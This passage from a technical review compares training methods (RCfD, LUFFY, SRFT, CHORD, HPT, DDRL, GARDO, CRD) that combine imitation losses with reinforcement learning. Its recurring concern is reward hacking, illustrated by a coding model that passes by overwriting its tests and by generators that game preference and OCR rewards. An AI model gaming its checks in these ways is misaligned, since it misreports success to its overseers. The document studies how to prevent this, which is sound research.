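$$R_{\text{RCfD}}(x,y)=-\big(r(x,y)-r(x,y_d)\big)^2$$

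If the demonstration scores 2, a response that scores 3 is penalized as much as one that scores 1. The policy therefore has no incentive to pursue the extreme scores at which reward models tend to fail, but it can still produce a response quite different from the demonstration.

In one experiment, a model continued movie reviews and a sentiment classifier rewarded positive ones. Another language model judged whether each review was positive and whether a person seemed to have written it.

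| Training | Classifier score | Positive | Seems human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 2.01 | 94% | 73% |
| SFT | 1.58 | 77% | 60% |
| RL, no penalty | 2.96 | 94% | 9% |
| RL, β = 0.1 | 2.52 | 94% | 74% |
| RL, β = 0.3 | 2.01 | 89% | 66% |
| RCfD | 1.97 | 93% | 68% |

RL without a penalty gamed the classifier and ruined the writing. RCfD avoided this, but so did a well-chosen KL penalty. Rita and colleagues emphasize that RCfD, unlike the penalty, did not need a search for the right weight. In a second experiment, on summarizing Reddit posts, RL without a penalty produced summaries that the judge rated as highly as any, so there was little gaming to prevent.

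The summaries also show a limit of the method. RCfD matched the demonstrations' average score almost exactly, 4.17 against 4.14, but its summaries were about 138 tokens long and the demonstrations about 40. The reward model did not give higher scores to short summaries, so matching the demonstrations' score did not make RCfD's summaries short. When the researchers added a separate reward for length, RCfD matched the demonstrations on that reward too.

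The same limit matters more when a reward has an exploit. In the coding example, a demonstrated program that passes its tests earns 1, and so does overwriting the tests. Because the scores are equal, RCfD gives both the maximum reward. It can stop a policy from exceeding a normal score, but it cannot distinguish between ways of reaching that score. An imitation loss at least makes the demonstrated way more likely.

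### Forgetting between stages

The same summarization experiment also tested SFT followed by DPO. After SFT, the summaries averaged 44 tokens, close to the length of the demonstrations. They grew to 69 tokens after 200 steps of DPO and 128 after 4,000. The judge rated the final summaries higher than those after SFT, but the model had lost the brevity it learned from the demonstrations.

Fernando, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Forgetting in LLM Supervised Fine-Tuning and Preference Learning*, prove that this kind of loss can be permanent. They measure a policy by a weighted sum of its two losses:

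$$\lambda f_{\text{DPO}}(\theta)+(1-\lambda)f_{\text{SFT}}(\theta)$$

For some datasets, a sequential pipeline stays a fixed distance above the minimum of this sum, no matter how long each stage lasts or what value λ takes between 0 and 1.

A simplified case shows why training on two losses in sequence can give a worse average loss than training on them jointly. Let the losses be (θ − 1)² and (θ + 1)², with equal weights. Training on the first and then the second converges to θ = −1, where the average loss is 2, and more steps on the second loss only bring θ closer to that point. Joint training converges to θ = 0, where the average loss is 1.

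The theorem covers DPO followed by SFT, the reverse of the usual order, as when a developer fine-tunes a finished chatbot on new data. It proves only that bad datasets exist, not that typical ones behave this way. Fernando and colleagues argue that a KL penalty cannot prevent the forgetting because the two stages use different data. This is consistent with InstructGPT, where a larger penalty failed to recover skills.

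Computing both losses at every step takes a lot of extra memory, so their main method, ALRIGHT, randomly selects DPO with probability λ and SFT otherwise for each update, which gives the joint objective on average. On Llama-3-8B, their joint methods improved on sequential training by up to 3% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and by up to 31% in win rate on preference data, with little extra compute.

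Their criterion is the trade-off between two losses, neither of which is a true reward, so a policy could reach the ideal trade-off and still game its specification if the comparisons favored gaming. The result supports joint training as a way to retain what the demonstrations taught, the same benefit PPO-ptx provided with pretraining text.

### Keeping or dropping the reference penalty

Some researchers still build new methods around the reference penalty. *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF*, by He, Qu and colleagues, combines it with PPO's limit on each update. The combined objective reduces to a weighted SFT loss, and they report better results than standard RL from human feedback.

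Work on reasoning models often drops the penalty. InstructGPT's poor ratings without the penalty (β = 0) don't show that this is a mistake, because its reward was a learned model, and such models become unreliable when the policy starts to write unfamiliar text. A program that checks a final number works equally well on unfamiliar text, which removes one reason for the penalty. The penalty can still be useful when the model can overwrite the test file.

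## Joint and sequential training of reasoning models compared

In 2025, several teams tried to merge supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and reinforcement learning (RL) into a single training stage for reasoning models. RL alone makes little progress on problems the model never solves, and SFT alone may teach a model to copy the form of a solution without learning to reason. The teams hoped that using both signals at once would avoid both problems.

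Four of the methods, LUFFY, SRFT, HPT and ReLIFT, are easy to compare because their developers all trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on roughly the same 46,000 mathematics problems, each with a solution by the larger model DeepSeek-R1. The reward depends on whether the final answer is correct. *Learning to Reason under Off-Policy Guidance* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2025), which introduces LUFFY, notes that such a reward largely avoids reward hacking, so these experiments measure capability. The rules for weighting imitation still matter for gaming because developers can apply them to rewards that can be exploited.

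### How each method weights imitation

For each problem, LUFFY forms a GRPO group from seven solutions written by the model and one demonstration written by DeepSeek-R1. Yan and colleagues don't divide by the standard deviation, so each solution's advantage is its reward minus the group's average. If all seven of the model's solutions fail, the demonstration's advantage is 1 − 1/8, or 0.875. If six succeed, it is 0.125, and if all seven succeed, it is zero. Demonstrations stay in the batches until the end of training, but they stop influencing the model on problems it always solves.

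LUFFY also treats likely and unlikely tokens differently. When a policy learns from text that another model wrote, the standard correction multiplies each token's update by the ratio of the two models' probabilities. Yan and colleagues set DeepSeek-R1's probability to 1, which leaves only π, the probability under the model in training. The update then almost ignores tokens that the model finds unlikely, although these may contain the reasoning it has yet to learn. In their experiments, the model soon became nearly deterministic and stopped improving. They therefore replaced π with π/(π + 0.1), which multiplies the gradient of log π by

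$$\frac{0.1\,\pi}{(\pi+0.1)^2}$$

At π = 0.01 this weight is 0.083, about eight times its value before the change. It peaks at 0.25 when π = 0.1 and falls to 0.09 at π = 0.9. An ordinary imitation loss has a weight of 1 at every probability. *Reuse your FLOPs* (2026), which reran LUFFY as a baseline, compared constants of 0.01, 0.1 and 0.2 and also chose 0.1.

Fu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *SRFT*, use each demonstration in two ways. They add it to the GRPO group as LUFFY does, and they also apply an SFT loss to it with the weight

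$$w_{\text{SFT}}=0.5\,e^{-H(\pi)}$$

where H is the policy's entropy. The weight is close to 0.5 for a nearly deterministic policy, 0.18 at an entropy of 1 nat and 0.07 at 2 nats. The aim is to protect an uncertain policy from being disrupted by text unlike its own. Imitation persists throughout training because the weight never reaches zero, and it becomes stronger as the policy grows more certain. The weight on the model's own correct solutions, 0.1e^H, moves in the opposite direction.

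Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *On-Policy RL Meets Off-Policy Experts*, introduce CHORD, which minimizes

$$(1-\mu)L_{\text{GRPO}}+\mu L_{\text{SFT}}$$

CHORD comes in two versions. CHORD-μ lowers the imitation weight μ from 0.9 to 0.05 over the first 200 steps of mathematics training and then holds it there, so a little imitation remains. CHORD-φ holds μ at 0.1 but multiplies the loss on each demonstrated token by p(1 − p), where p is the model's probability for that token. This factor is 0.25 at p = 0.5 and about 0.01 at p = 0.01 or p = 0.99, so the model learns most from tokens it is unsure about and little from those to which it gives very high or very low probability.

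The token weights address a problem that Zhang and colleagues observed with a plain imitation loss. Without token weights, every fixed value of μ they tried did worse than the decaying schedule. Values of 0.1 and 0.5 did worse than 0.02, which was not much better than RL alone. The researchers had started from models already trained to follow instructions, and DeepSeek-R1's long solutions disrupted those models' own way of writing. When they used μ = 0.1 on a base model, which had no such training, its reward rose steadily.

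*Towards a Unified View of Large Language Model Post-Training* describes HPT, which chooses between imitation and RL for each problem after the model has attempted it eight times. HPT uses imitation if the number of correct attempts is no higher than a threshold, set at zero for Qwen models and two for Llama. The share of demonstrations in training fell as the model improved and settled at a small but non-zero level. More imitation did not help a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters, whose average mathematics score was 41.9 with a threshold of zero, 38.7 with one and 39.0 with two.

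ReLIFT, described in *Learning What Reinforcement Learning Can't* (Ma, Liang et al., 2025), takes one SFT step each time it has collected a full batch of problems with no successful rollout. These steps become rarer as the model improves, but they can occur at any point in training. The design follows from a preliminary comparison of RL and SFT on problems sorted by how often the original model solved them. RL did better on the easy and medium problems, and SFT did better on those the model had failed in all eight attempts. SFT also made the model fail some problems it could solve before.

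*Beyond Two-Stage Training* (Chen et al.) proposes BRIDGE, a method that uses bilevel optimization, in which one optimization problem contains another. The inner problem is RL, and the outer problem is imitation, optimized to account for its effect on RL. Training mixes the RL and imitation gradients and favors changes that make joint training earn more reward than RL alone. Imitation continues alongside RL, but the reward influences what the model learns by imitating.

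### If the reward had an exploit

HPT and ReLIFT stop imitating once a coding model passes its tests by overwriting them. LUFFY has the same weakness in a less obvious form. If all seven of the model's attempts pass by overwriting the tests, they earn the same reward as the demonstration, which also passes, so the demonstration's advantage is zero.

CHORD-φ doesn't consult the reward when it weights demonstrations, but its token weights cause a different problem. In the earlier example, honest attempts earn 0.6 on average and overwriting the tests earns 1. Treat each strategy as a single token, let p be the probability of an honest attempt, and let λ be the weight of imitation relative to reward. With the factor p(1 − p), the derivative of the objective with respect to the score of the honest strategy is

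$$p(1-p)\big[\lambda(1-p)-0.4\big]$$

For any λ up to 0.4, this is negative for every p, so training drives honesty to zero. An ordinary imitation loss with λ = 0.1 would keep the model honest 25% of the time. At λ = 1, the token-weighted loss settles at 40% gaming, whereas the ordinary loss eliminates gaming. An ordinary loss pushes the model strongly toward demonstrated behavior that has become rare, and CHORD-φ gives up that effect to keep training stable. LUFFY's token weights also approach zero for very unlikely tokens.

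CHORD-μ keeps an ordinary imitation loss, but a weight as small as 0.05 left gaming at 88% in the same example. SRFT looks more promising because a policy that always writes the same exploit has low entropy, so the imitation weight would approach its maximum of 0.5 when the model most needed correcting. Whether 0.5 is enough would depend on how much more reward the exploit earns, and varied text around the exploit could keep entropy high and the imitation weight low.

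### The gains in the original papers

The table compares each joint method with the sequential pipeline that its own developers trained. CHORD's average covers one AMC test and two years of the AIME, a harder mathematics competition, so its scores are much lower than the others. SRFT's average leaves out AIME 2025, which makes its scores higher.

| Method | Number of mathematics tests | Joint training | SFT, then RL |
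|---|---|---|---|
| LUFFY | 6 | 50.1 | 48.2 |
| SRFT | 5 | 59.1 | 54.5 |
| HPT | 6 | 52.7 | 46.5 |
| CHORD-φ | 3 | 32.6 | 30.6 |

Ma and colleagues reported that ReLIFT averaged 52.6 over five mathematics tests and one general knowledge test, 6.7 points better than earlier RL methods. They found that it also beat SFT followed by RL.

Yan and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B, a general-purpose model that is much weaker at mathematics, on a harder set of problems. RL alone failed because the model almost never found a correct answer, and its training reward fell to zero. With LUFFY, the reward rose steadily. Demonstrations gave the block-stacking robot the same benefit.

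LUFFY also retained more ability outside mathematics than SFT followed by RL, averaging 57.8 on three tests compared with 44.8. RL without demonstrations scored 57.3, so LUFFY mostly avoided the damage that a separate SFT stage had caused. On a set of 500 mathematics problems, the HPT model solved 58 that a model trained with RL alone did not, and failed on 15 that the RL model solved.

Yan and colleagues also tested a plain persistent imitation loss. For every problem, they applied RL to seven rollouts and an unmodified SFT loss to one demonstration, for the whole run. The model averaged 40.1 in mathematics, below SFT alone at 44.1, RL alone at 45.5 and SFT followed by RL at 48.2. It also wrote very long solutions, so the run took over 70% more computing time than LUFFY. But this model had no SFT stage before RL, so the experiment doesn't show how the same loss would affect a model that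 had already been through SFT.

Fu and colleagues had better results with a simple sum of the two losses. In a preliminary experiment, a model trained this way learned more efficiently than one trained with SFT followed by RL. The weight mattered a great deal, though. Fixing SRFT's imitation weight at 1 lowered its average score from 59.1 to 55.1. Treating unlikely tokens differently doesn't always help. Replacing HPT's SFT loss with LUFFY's method of learning from demonstrations lowered the smaller Qwen model's score from 41.9 to 38.1. This result suggests that an ordinary imitation loss can work well if training applies it only to problems the model can't solve.

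Solution length roughly indicates how closely each method makes a model resemble its demonstrator. In the CHORD experiments, solutions from the demonstrator, DeepSeek-R1, averaged 6,132 tokens. The CHORD-μ model's averaged 6,081, even though the imitation weight was 0.05 for most of the run. The averages were 4,830 for the best SFT model followed by RL, 2,444 for CHORD-φ and 1,423 for RL alone. A small persistent weight can thus preserve the demonstrator's style, although CHORD-φ was slightly more accurate on two of the three mathematics tests.

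Zhang and colleagues also ran an experiment on medical questions, where no program can check the answer and a language model served as the judge. RL alone scored 76.8, CHORD-μ 80.6 and CHORD-φ 81.3. Answers averaged 685 tokens after RL alone, 1,395 after CHORD-μ and 1,128 after CHORD-φ. The demonstrations averaged 550 tokens, so the imitation loss did not keep the answers close to the demonstrated length. The longer answers may have been better, or the judge may have given higher scores to longer answers regardless of quality. Telling these apart would take a separate measure of quality.

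### Two bugs in the sequential baselines

The two bugs Limozin and colleagues found had weakened the sequential pipeline in many of these comparisons. The larger one was in DeepSpeed. A large batch of examples doesn't fit in a graphics processor's memory, so training software splits it into smaller pieces, adds up their gradients and then updates the model once. To save more memory, developers can keep the optimizer, which computes the update, in the computer's main memory. In that configuration, DeepSpeed copied only the first piece's gradient to the optimizer, so with eight pieces, seven eighths of the examples would have had no effect.

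The second bug was that OpenRLHF, a training framework, averaged the loss within each piece of the batch and then averaged those averages. If one piece contains 1,000 tokens of demonstrated text and another contains 9,000, each token in the short piece counts nine times as much as each token in the long one. Limozin and colleagues found the same error in Llama-Factory and in early versions of verl, two other frameworks.

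Correcting both bugs raised the SFT model's average by 5.7 points. Fixing only the DeepSpeed bug raised it by 5.1 points, and fixing only the averaging error raised it by 0.8. A separate implementation in verl, which doesn't use DeepSpeed, scored within 0.2 points of the corrected version, so the corrected figure is unlikely to be specific to one framework.

The DeepSpeed bug weakened SFT baselines but not the joint methods, which used verl, where the bug did not occur. LUFFY trained its SFT baseline with OpenRLHF and DeepSpeed. ReLIFT trained its baseline with Llama-Factory, which can run into the same bug, but has not released its exact settings. Other papers reused LUFFY's baseline or followed its setup. SRFT's baseline was weak for another reason, its low learning rate.

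Limozin and colleagues then compared the corrected pipeline with five joint methods. The fifth, Prefix-RFT, gives the model the beginning of a demonstration and lets it write the rest. The table shows average scores over six mathematics tests for Qwen and five for Llama.

| Method | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, mathematics | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, other subjects | Llama-3.1-8B, mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 52.2 | 52.4 | 33.9 |
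| SFT, then RL | 57.0 | 59.9 | 43.7 |
| LUFFY, rerun | 46.3 | 58.0 | 14.4 |
| ReLIFT, rerun | 48.8 | 56.2 | 15.6 |
| SRFT, published | 53.2 | 62.5 | 16.2 |
| Prefix-RFT, published | 51.8 | 58.4 | 17.0 |
| HPT, published | 52.7 | 59.0 | 21.5 |

In mathematics, SFT followed by RL beat the best joint method by 3.8 points with Qwen and by 22.2 with Llama. With Llama, even SFT alone beat every joint method by more than 12 points. The Qwen result does not depend on a long RL stage. With a learning rate five times higher and only 50 RL steps, the sequential pipeline still averaged 55.6, using less than half the compute that Limozin and colleagues estimated for ReLIFT.

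They attribute the gap to how often the model succeeds when RL begins. After SFT, Qwen solved more than 80% of its training problems at the start of RL and Llama about 60%, so most groups contained successes to learn from. LUFFY and ReLIFT started with far fewer successes, and neither exceeded 30% with Llama. A joint method has to teach the model enough mathematics to earn some reward while already optimizing for that reward.

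The joint methods may also have received less imitation training overall. The SFT stage trains on the 46,000 demonstrations three times with a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵. LUFFY uses 64,000 demonstrations over 500 steps with a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, and each demonstration shares its group with seven rollouts. Update size depends strongly on the learning rate, so LUFFY moves the model much less toward the demonstrations. If this partly explains the results, they are evidence for learning thoroughly from demonstrations at the start, and weaker evidence against continuing to use them afterwards.

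### How far the correction reaches

Outside mathematics, SRFT's published average of 62.5 is higher than the sequential pipeline's 59.9. Most of the difference comes from GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions, where SRFT scored 46.4 and the pipeline 40.6. With so few questions, a single score has a standard error of about 3.5 points, so SRFT's lead on this test is uncertain. The same test shows that SFT can hurt performance. SFT alone scored 24.6, about what guessing would achieve on questions with four options, and RL then recovered most of the loss.

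Limozin and colleagues reran only LUFFY and ReLIFT, once each, and took the scores of the other three joint methods from the original papers. Their own SFT and sequential results are averages over three runs. Variation between runs is unlikely to explain the gap, since the sequential pipeline's mathematics average had a standard deviation of only 0.3. Differences in implementation could explain some of it. LUFFY scored 46.3 in the rerun, but its developers had reported 50.1, and *Towards a Unified View of Large Language Model Post-Training* gives 49.8. All three figures are below the corrected score for SFT alone.

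SRFT's published score is harder to check. HPT's developers had to write their own version of SRFT because the official code was not public. Their version averaged 44.2 over the six mathematics tests, nine points below the published figure. Fu and colleagues also graded final answers with different software than Limozin and colleagues used. Even if we accept SRFT's published scores, the corrected pipeline leads by 62.5 to 59.1 on the five mathematics tests that its developers chose.

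The published Llama results also come from different setups. Yan and colleagues trained Llama on only about 7,300 easier problems because RL alone failed on the full set, and they simplified the instructions because the model couldn't follow the longer ones. Limozin and colleagues found that Llama followed the longer instructions easily after a correct SFT stage. The low scores of the two methods that Limozin and colleagues reran suggest that differences in setup don't explain most of the gap.

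They did not test CHORD or BRIDGE, but they list CHORD among the methods whose baselines deserve the same scrutiny. Zhang and colleagues trained their SFT models with Llama-Factory, which had the averaging error. If the error affected those models, CHORD's lead of about two points over SFT followed by RL could shrink or disappear. However, CHORD's setting differs because its models could already follow instructions before training on the new demonstrations.

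Joint training doesn't always beat RL alone. Zhang and colleagues used a benchmark where a model has to call the right software tool with the right inputs. RL alone scored 77.1. Among the joint methods, CHORD-φ scored 78.5, LUFFY 76.1 and SRFT 73.6, although LUFFY and SRFT had ten times as many demonstrations as CHORD. The demonstrations came from DeepSeek-R1, whose long deliberations are of little use for short tool calls. With demonstrations from a weaker model whose style was closer to the learner's, SFT followed by RL improved from 76.1 to 77.7 and CHORD-μ from 77.6 to 78.1. How well the demonstrations suit the model can therefore matter as much as the order of training.

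All these experiments used models with at most about 8 billion parameters. Limozin and colleagues trained only on mathematics, so their correction provides little evidence about code, the domain of the test-overwriting example.

### What each stage undoes

Even in a well-implemented sequential pipeline, the second stage undoes some of what the first achieved. In *On the Non-decoupling of Supervised Fine-tuning and Reinforcement Learning in Post-training*, Niu and colleagues (2026) prove that RL after SFT raises the SFT loss, and that SFT after RL lowers the reward. The basic reason is that if a policy has already reached the lowest possible SFT loss, any change RL makes to its predictions on the demonstrations can only increase that loss. Likewise, a policy that already earns the highest possible reward can't earn more by imitating.

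A higher SFT loss is not itself gaming, because a policy can make the demonstrations less probable by finding better solutions. The theorems therefore do not show that a sequential pipeline drifts toward gaming. In Limozin and colleagues' experiments, RL shortened Qwen's solutions from about 5,000 tokens to 3,700 while its average mathematics score rose from 52.2 to 57.0. The shorter solutions were less like DeepSeek-R1's, so the SFT loss probably rose even though the model had become better at the intended task.

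The size of the increase in SFT loss is also a poor guide to how much a model is gaming its specification. Suppose a model after SFT uses two honest methods equally often, just as its demonstrators did. If RL moves it to using the more reliable method 90% of the time, its SFT loss rises by about 0.51 nats without any gaming. If RL instead keeps the balance between the methods but makes the model overwrite the tests in 5% of attempts, the loss rises by only 0.05 nats, about a tenth as much.

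SFT after RL can change results substantially. Fu and colleagues found that RL alone gave an average of 49.4 on five mathematics tests, but adding an SFT stage afterwards reduced it to 37.4. A KL penalty during that stage raised the average only to 38.3, while SFT followed by RL reached 52.5. The drop after SFT was a real loss because the reward was correctness, but a drop in a flawed reward could accompany an improvement. If RL had taught the coding model always to overwrite its tests, a later SFT stage that restored honest attempts would lower the proxy reward from 1 to 0.6 and raise the true reward from 0 to 0.6.

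## Supervised losses against reward hacking in image and video generation

The comparisons of reasoning models mostly used rewards that are hard to game. Rewards for images and videos are much easier to game, and people can look at the results and vote on them, so image and video generators are better for testing whether a supervised loss prevents gaming.

### What gaming looks like in images

Like the diffusion policies in offline RL, an image diffusion model turns random noise into its output step by step. To train one, developers add noise ε to a real image and have the network predict that noise. The diffusion loss is the squared error,

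$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,c)-\epsilon\|^2$$

where x_t is the image at noise level t and c is the prompt. With suitable weights on the noise levels, minimizing this loss also minimizes the forward KL from the training data, so it is the counterpart of the SFT loss. In RL, each denoising step counts as an action, and the reward arrives when the image is finished.

Some rewards, such as ImageReward, PickScore and HPS, are models that predict which image people would prefer. Others check specific properties. GenEval checks whether the requested objects appear in the right number, color and position, and an OCR reward checks whether the image contains the requested text.

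In *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models*, Liang, Zhang and Yang (2026) found that models trained on preference rewards drift toward a few recurring styles and colors. Rewards that check a single property usually do more damage. A model trained only on GenEval draws the requested objects but often simplifies or omits the background. *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (2026), a survey, also lists oversaturated colors, extreme contrast and text distorted to raise its OCR score.

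In *Large-scale Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models*, Zhang, Tzeng and colleagues (2024) trained Stable Diffusion 2 on 1.5 million prompts, alternating RL updates with diffusion-loss updates on pretraining images. Raters preferred the trained model's images to the original model's 80.3% of the time. An earlier method, ReFL, scored higher on the training reward (1.29 versus 0.85), but raters ranked it fourth of five fine-tuning methods, and its images could be full of excessive detail and noise. ReFL's objective also includes the pretraining loss, according to *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024), so including a supervised loss does not guarantee that a model won't game its reward.

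### DDRL on video

The largest test is the one by Ye and colleagues, whose theory came up earlier. For each prompt, their method, DDRL, generates eight videos and also takes one from a dataset. At each noise level it minimizes

$$\|\epsilon_\theta(\tilde x_t,t,c)-\epsilon\|^2-A\,\log\pi_\theta(x_t\,|\,x_{t+1},c),\qquad A=\frac{r-\text{mean}(r)}{\beta\,\text{std}(r)}$$

where x̃ is the dataset video with noise added and x is a video the model generated. A smaller β gives the reward more weight.

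They trained the 2- and 14-billion-parameter versions of the video model Cosmos2.5. The model's developers had already fine-tuned it on a high-quality dataset of people, robots, driving and other scenes, and the videos for DDRL came from the same dataset. Two other methods, DanceGRPO and FlowGRPO, started from the same checkpoint. DanceGRPO has no penalty, so it amounts to SFT followed by plain RL. FlowGRPO adds a reverse-KL penalty toward the fine-tuned model.

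This is close to the comparison that the language experiments lacked, because every method had the same SFT stage and only DDRL kept using the SFT data. But the methods also trained on different numbers of denoising steps, and FlowGRPO used guidance (which strengthens the prompt's influence) during training, while DDRL did not.

After 256 iterations, gaming was clear in the three DanceGRPO and FlowGRPO runs. In blind votes, people preferred the original model's videos to the runs' videos between 32% and 84% of the time, depending on the run, and preferred the trained models' videos at most 8% of the time. The remaining votes were ties. People preferred DDRL's videos to the original model's in 32% of votes, and the original model's in 16%.

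To give the other methods a better chance in the main comparison, Ye and colleagues stopped all training at 128 iterations and spent over 15% of their computing budget on tuning the baselines. The table shows the reward from VideoAlign, a model that scores visual quality, motion and agreement with the prompt. The number in parentheses is the percentage of votes for DDRL minus the percentage for the other method.

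| Model and task | No RL | DanceGRPO | FlowGRPO | DDRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2B, text to video | 0.408 (22.9) | 0.715 (10.5) | 0.408 (6.7) | 0.604 |
| 2B, image to video | 0.079 (4.2) | 0.254 (6.4) | 0.069 (13.0) | 0.177 |
| 14B, text to video | 0.359 (8.4) | 0.494 (4.9) | 0.476 (6.7) | 0.555 |
| 14B, image to video | 0.058 (12.5) | 0.160 (5.9) | 0.128 (11.6) | 0.134 |

DDRL also led all twelve comparisons with a second reward, VBench, by 3.1 to 15.7 points. The roughly 9,600 votes come to about 400 per comparison. If half the votes were ties, each lead has a standard error of about 3.5 points. The smaller leads are therefore uncertain individually, but DDRL led in all 24 comparisons. Only fifteen people voted, and about half of them co-authored the paper. They didn't know which method had made which video, but people who had worked on the project might recognize an oversaturated DanceGRPO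 clip.

The votes also suggest that stopping early prevented much of the gaming. In seven of the eight settings, DanceGRPO lost to DDRL by a smaller margin than the untrained model did, so its videos were probably no worse overall than the untrained model's. One warning sign remained in text-to-video generation with the smaller model, where DDRL improved the visual, motion and prompt-following scores, but DanceGRPO improved only the first two and its prompt-following score fell from 1.69 to 1.50.

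In a separate experiment, Ye and colleagues tested whether DDRL could replace a separate SFT stage. They compared DDRL applied directly to a pretrained model with 20,000 iterations of SFT followed by DDRL on the same dataset. The two reached similar rewards and similar diffusion losses (0.119 and 0.121). Both kept the supervised loss during RL, so the experiment doesn't show whether that loss should persist.

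### Is the reverse-KL penalty unreliable?

Ye and colleagues attribute the other methods' reward hacking to measuring the penalty along the policy's own denoising path. For a diffusion model, the reverse KL sums the squared differences between the policy's and the reference model's noise predictions along that path. Once the path reaches partly denoised videos unlike any the reference was trained on, the reference's predictions are a poor standard, and small differences at each step can add up to a large change in the video.

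With a large penalty weight (β = 0.1), the KL divergence leveled off partway through training, but unrealistic noise textures still appeared in later videos. The silent teachers in Cohen and colleagues' experiment also stayed within a KL limit.

Ye and colleagues tested the argument more directly in an image experiment. They trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on the OCR reward and used images generated by the original model as DDRL's dataset. FlowGRPO and DDRL were therefore both anchored to the original model, but FlowGRPO used the policy's images for this and DDRL used the original model's. The researchers compared checkpoints with similar OCR scores.

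| Training | OCR (the reward) | ImageReward | PickScore | DDRL's lead in votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No RL | 0.566 | 1.13 | 0.865 | – |
| DanceGRPO | 0.846 | 0.80 | 0.837 | 53.0 |
| FlowGRPO | 0.845 | 1.03 | 0.855 | 22.1 |
| DDRL | 0.823 | 1.14 | 0.865 | 0 |

FlowGRPO and DanceGRPO tended to produce simplified images with large, centered captions. DDRL kept the original model's style, although its training images often contained badly written text. The original model generated those images, so DDRL's advantage here can't be due to better data.

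Other studies disagree about how well a reverse KL penalty works. Liang and colleagues found that it mainly slows training, and that runs with and without it looked similarly gamed once they reached the same reward. But *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares FlowGRPO with and without the penalty at the same GenEval score of 0.95, and lists an ImageReward of 1.03 with it and 0.44 without it. The original model scored 0.87. *dFlowGRPO* (2026) also reports that a KL penalty reduced gaming and improved most rewards not used in training.

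He, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *GARDO*, got good results on the same OCR task with a penalty of β = 0.01. Their model reached an OCR score of 0.86 while ImageReward rose from 0.83 to 0.90. Because they did not divide rewards by their standard deviation, the same β is a stronger penalty when that deviation is below 1. Some of the failure that Ye and colleagues attribute to reverse KL may therefore come from reward scaling. The evidence supports the narrower claim that a low reverse KL doesn't guarantee good images.

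### Why the supervised loss works here

Forward KL has the opposite weakness, described earlier, of giving new behavior only a small penalty, but in these experiments that mattered less than the unreliability of reverse KL.

A likely reason is that gaming in images and videos changes the style of almost everything the model produces. A model that oversaturates every video becomes worse at predicting the noise in realistic ones, so the diffusion loss rises. Ye and colleagues observed that when this loss rose by more than 10%, a model's outputs were mostly gamed. The loss would be a much worse warning sign if the model could learn to game while still fitting the data well.

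In its video experiments, DDRL also had a dataset video for every prompt used in RL. The supervised loss could therefore correct the model on those same prompts, without relying on demonstrations for other prompts to generalize.

### Penalizing only suspicious images

GARDO applies a reverse-KL penalty, not a supervised loss, to only the roughly 10% of images whose reward looks most suspicious. To find them, it compares each image's rank in the batch under the training reward with its average rank under two other reward models. For example, if the training reward is OCR and an image ranks above 90% of the batch on it but above only 20% and 30% on the other two, its suspicion score is 0.9 − 0.25 = 0.65. GARDO therefore has a source of information other than the reward that the policy is exploiting, which the robot-learning Q-filter lacked.

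GARDO also replaces its reference with the current policy at least once every 100 gradient steps, so that an outdated reference doesn't hold back learning. Finally, it gives extra weight to good images that differ from others generated for the same prompt. The table shows results after 2,000 steps of training on GenEval.

| Training | GenEval (the reward) | ImageReward | HPSv3 | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
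| Original model | 0.63 | 0.83 | 9.70 | 21.8 |
| GRPO, no penalty | 0.95 | 0.73 | 6.73 | 15.6 |
| GRPO, β = 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.97 | 10.17 | 21.7 |
| GARDO without the diversity weighting | 0.95 | 0.90 | 8.61 | 20.0 |
| GARDO | 0.95 | 0.95 | 9.27 | 25.0 |

GARDO earned as much reward as unpenalized training and avoided most of the damage. HPSv3 is a fairer test of this than ImageReward, which is one of the two models GARDO used to find suspicious images. On HPSv3, GARDO scored slightly below the original model. The ordinary penalty scored higher than GARDO there but earned much less reward in the same number of steps. These are all automatic scores, as He and colleagues collected no human votes.

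The selective penalty interfered less with learning new abilities than a constant penalty did. In a counting task, He and colleagues trained models on images of one to nine objects and tested them on ten. GARDO drew ten objects correctly 38% of the time, compared with 28% without a penalty, 9% with a constant penalty of β = 0.04 and 1% for the original model.

### A fixed anchor that tightens with reward

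Zhu and colleagues identify a drawback of replacing the reference. If training reaches its optimum before each replacement, every round multiplies the probabilities by e^(r/β), so the total factor after K rounds is e^(Kr/β). In the earlier coding example with β = 0.1, gaming would rise from 0.1% to 5% after one round, 75% after two and 99% after three. GARDO replaces its reference long before reaching an optimum, so it should drift much more slowly. In its longer OCR run, from 600 to 1,400 steps, the reward rose from 0.92 to 0.96 while HPSv3 fell from 9.75 to 9.51.

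Zhu and colleagues' own method, centered reward distillation (CRD), uses both a moving reference and a fixed one. It starts from DPO's formula, which expresses reward through the log-ratio of policy to reference, and removes the formula's constant by subtracting the average over a group of images for the same prompt. CRD then trains the model so that the centered log-ratios, measured against the slowly moving reference, match the centered rewards. It estimates each log-ratio by comparing how well the policy and this reference predict noise added to the same image.

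CRD uses a separate penalty to keep the model close to the original model run with guidance, which makes the original's images much better. The penalty is proportional to the image's reward, so an image with a reward of 0.2 gets a fifth of the full penalty applied at a reward of 1. This lets the model change more freely while it is failing and restrains it when high scores might come from an exploit. The Q-filter does nearly the reverse, since it drops the constraint when the policy's action looks better than the demonstration.

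CRD raised GenEval from 0.63 to 0.93 and ImageReward from 0.87 to 0.98. DiffusionNFT, a related method with a moving reference, reached 0.92 on GenEval, but its ImageReward fell to 0.63. On the OCR task, CRD scored 0.92 and left ImageReward unchanged at 0.87, while DiffusionNFT scored 0.97 and its ImageReward fell to −0.81. FlowGRPO with its ordinary penalty scored higher than CRD on GenEval and ImageReward but lower on PickScore and aesthetics, so CRD was not clearly better. CRD's main advantage over FlowGRPO was faster training.

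No experiment compares DDRL, GARDO and CRD directly. The methods are partly compatible. Zhu and colleagues suggest adding SFT updates or DDRL's data loss to CRD, mainly to preserve diversity and teach behavior that the original model rarely produces.

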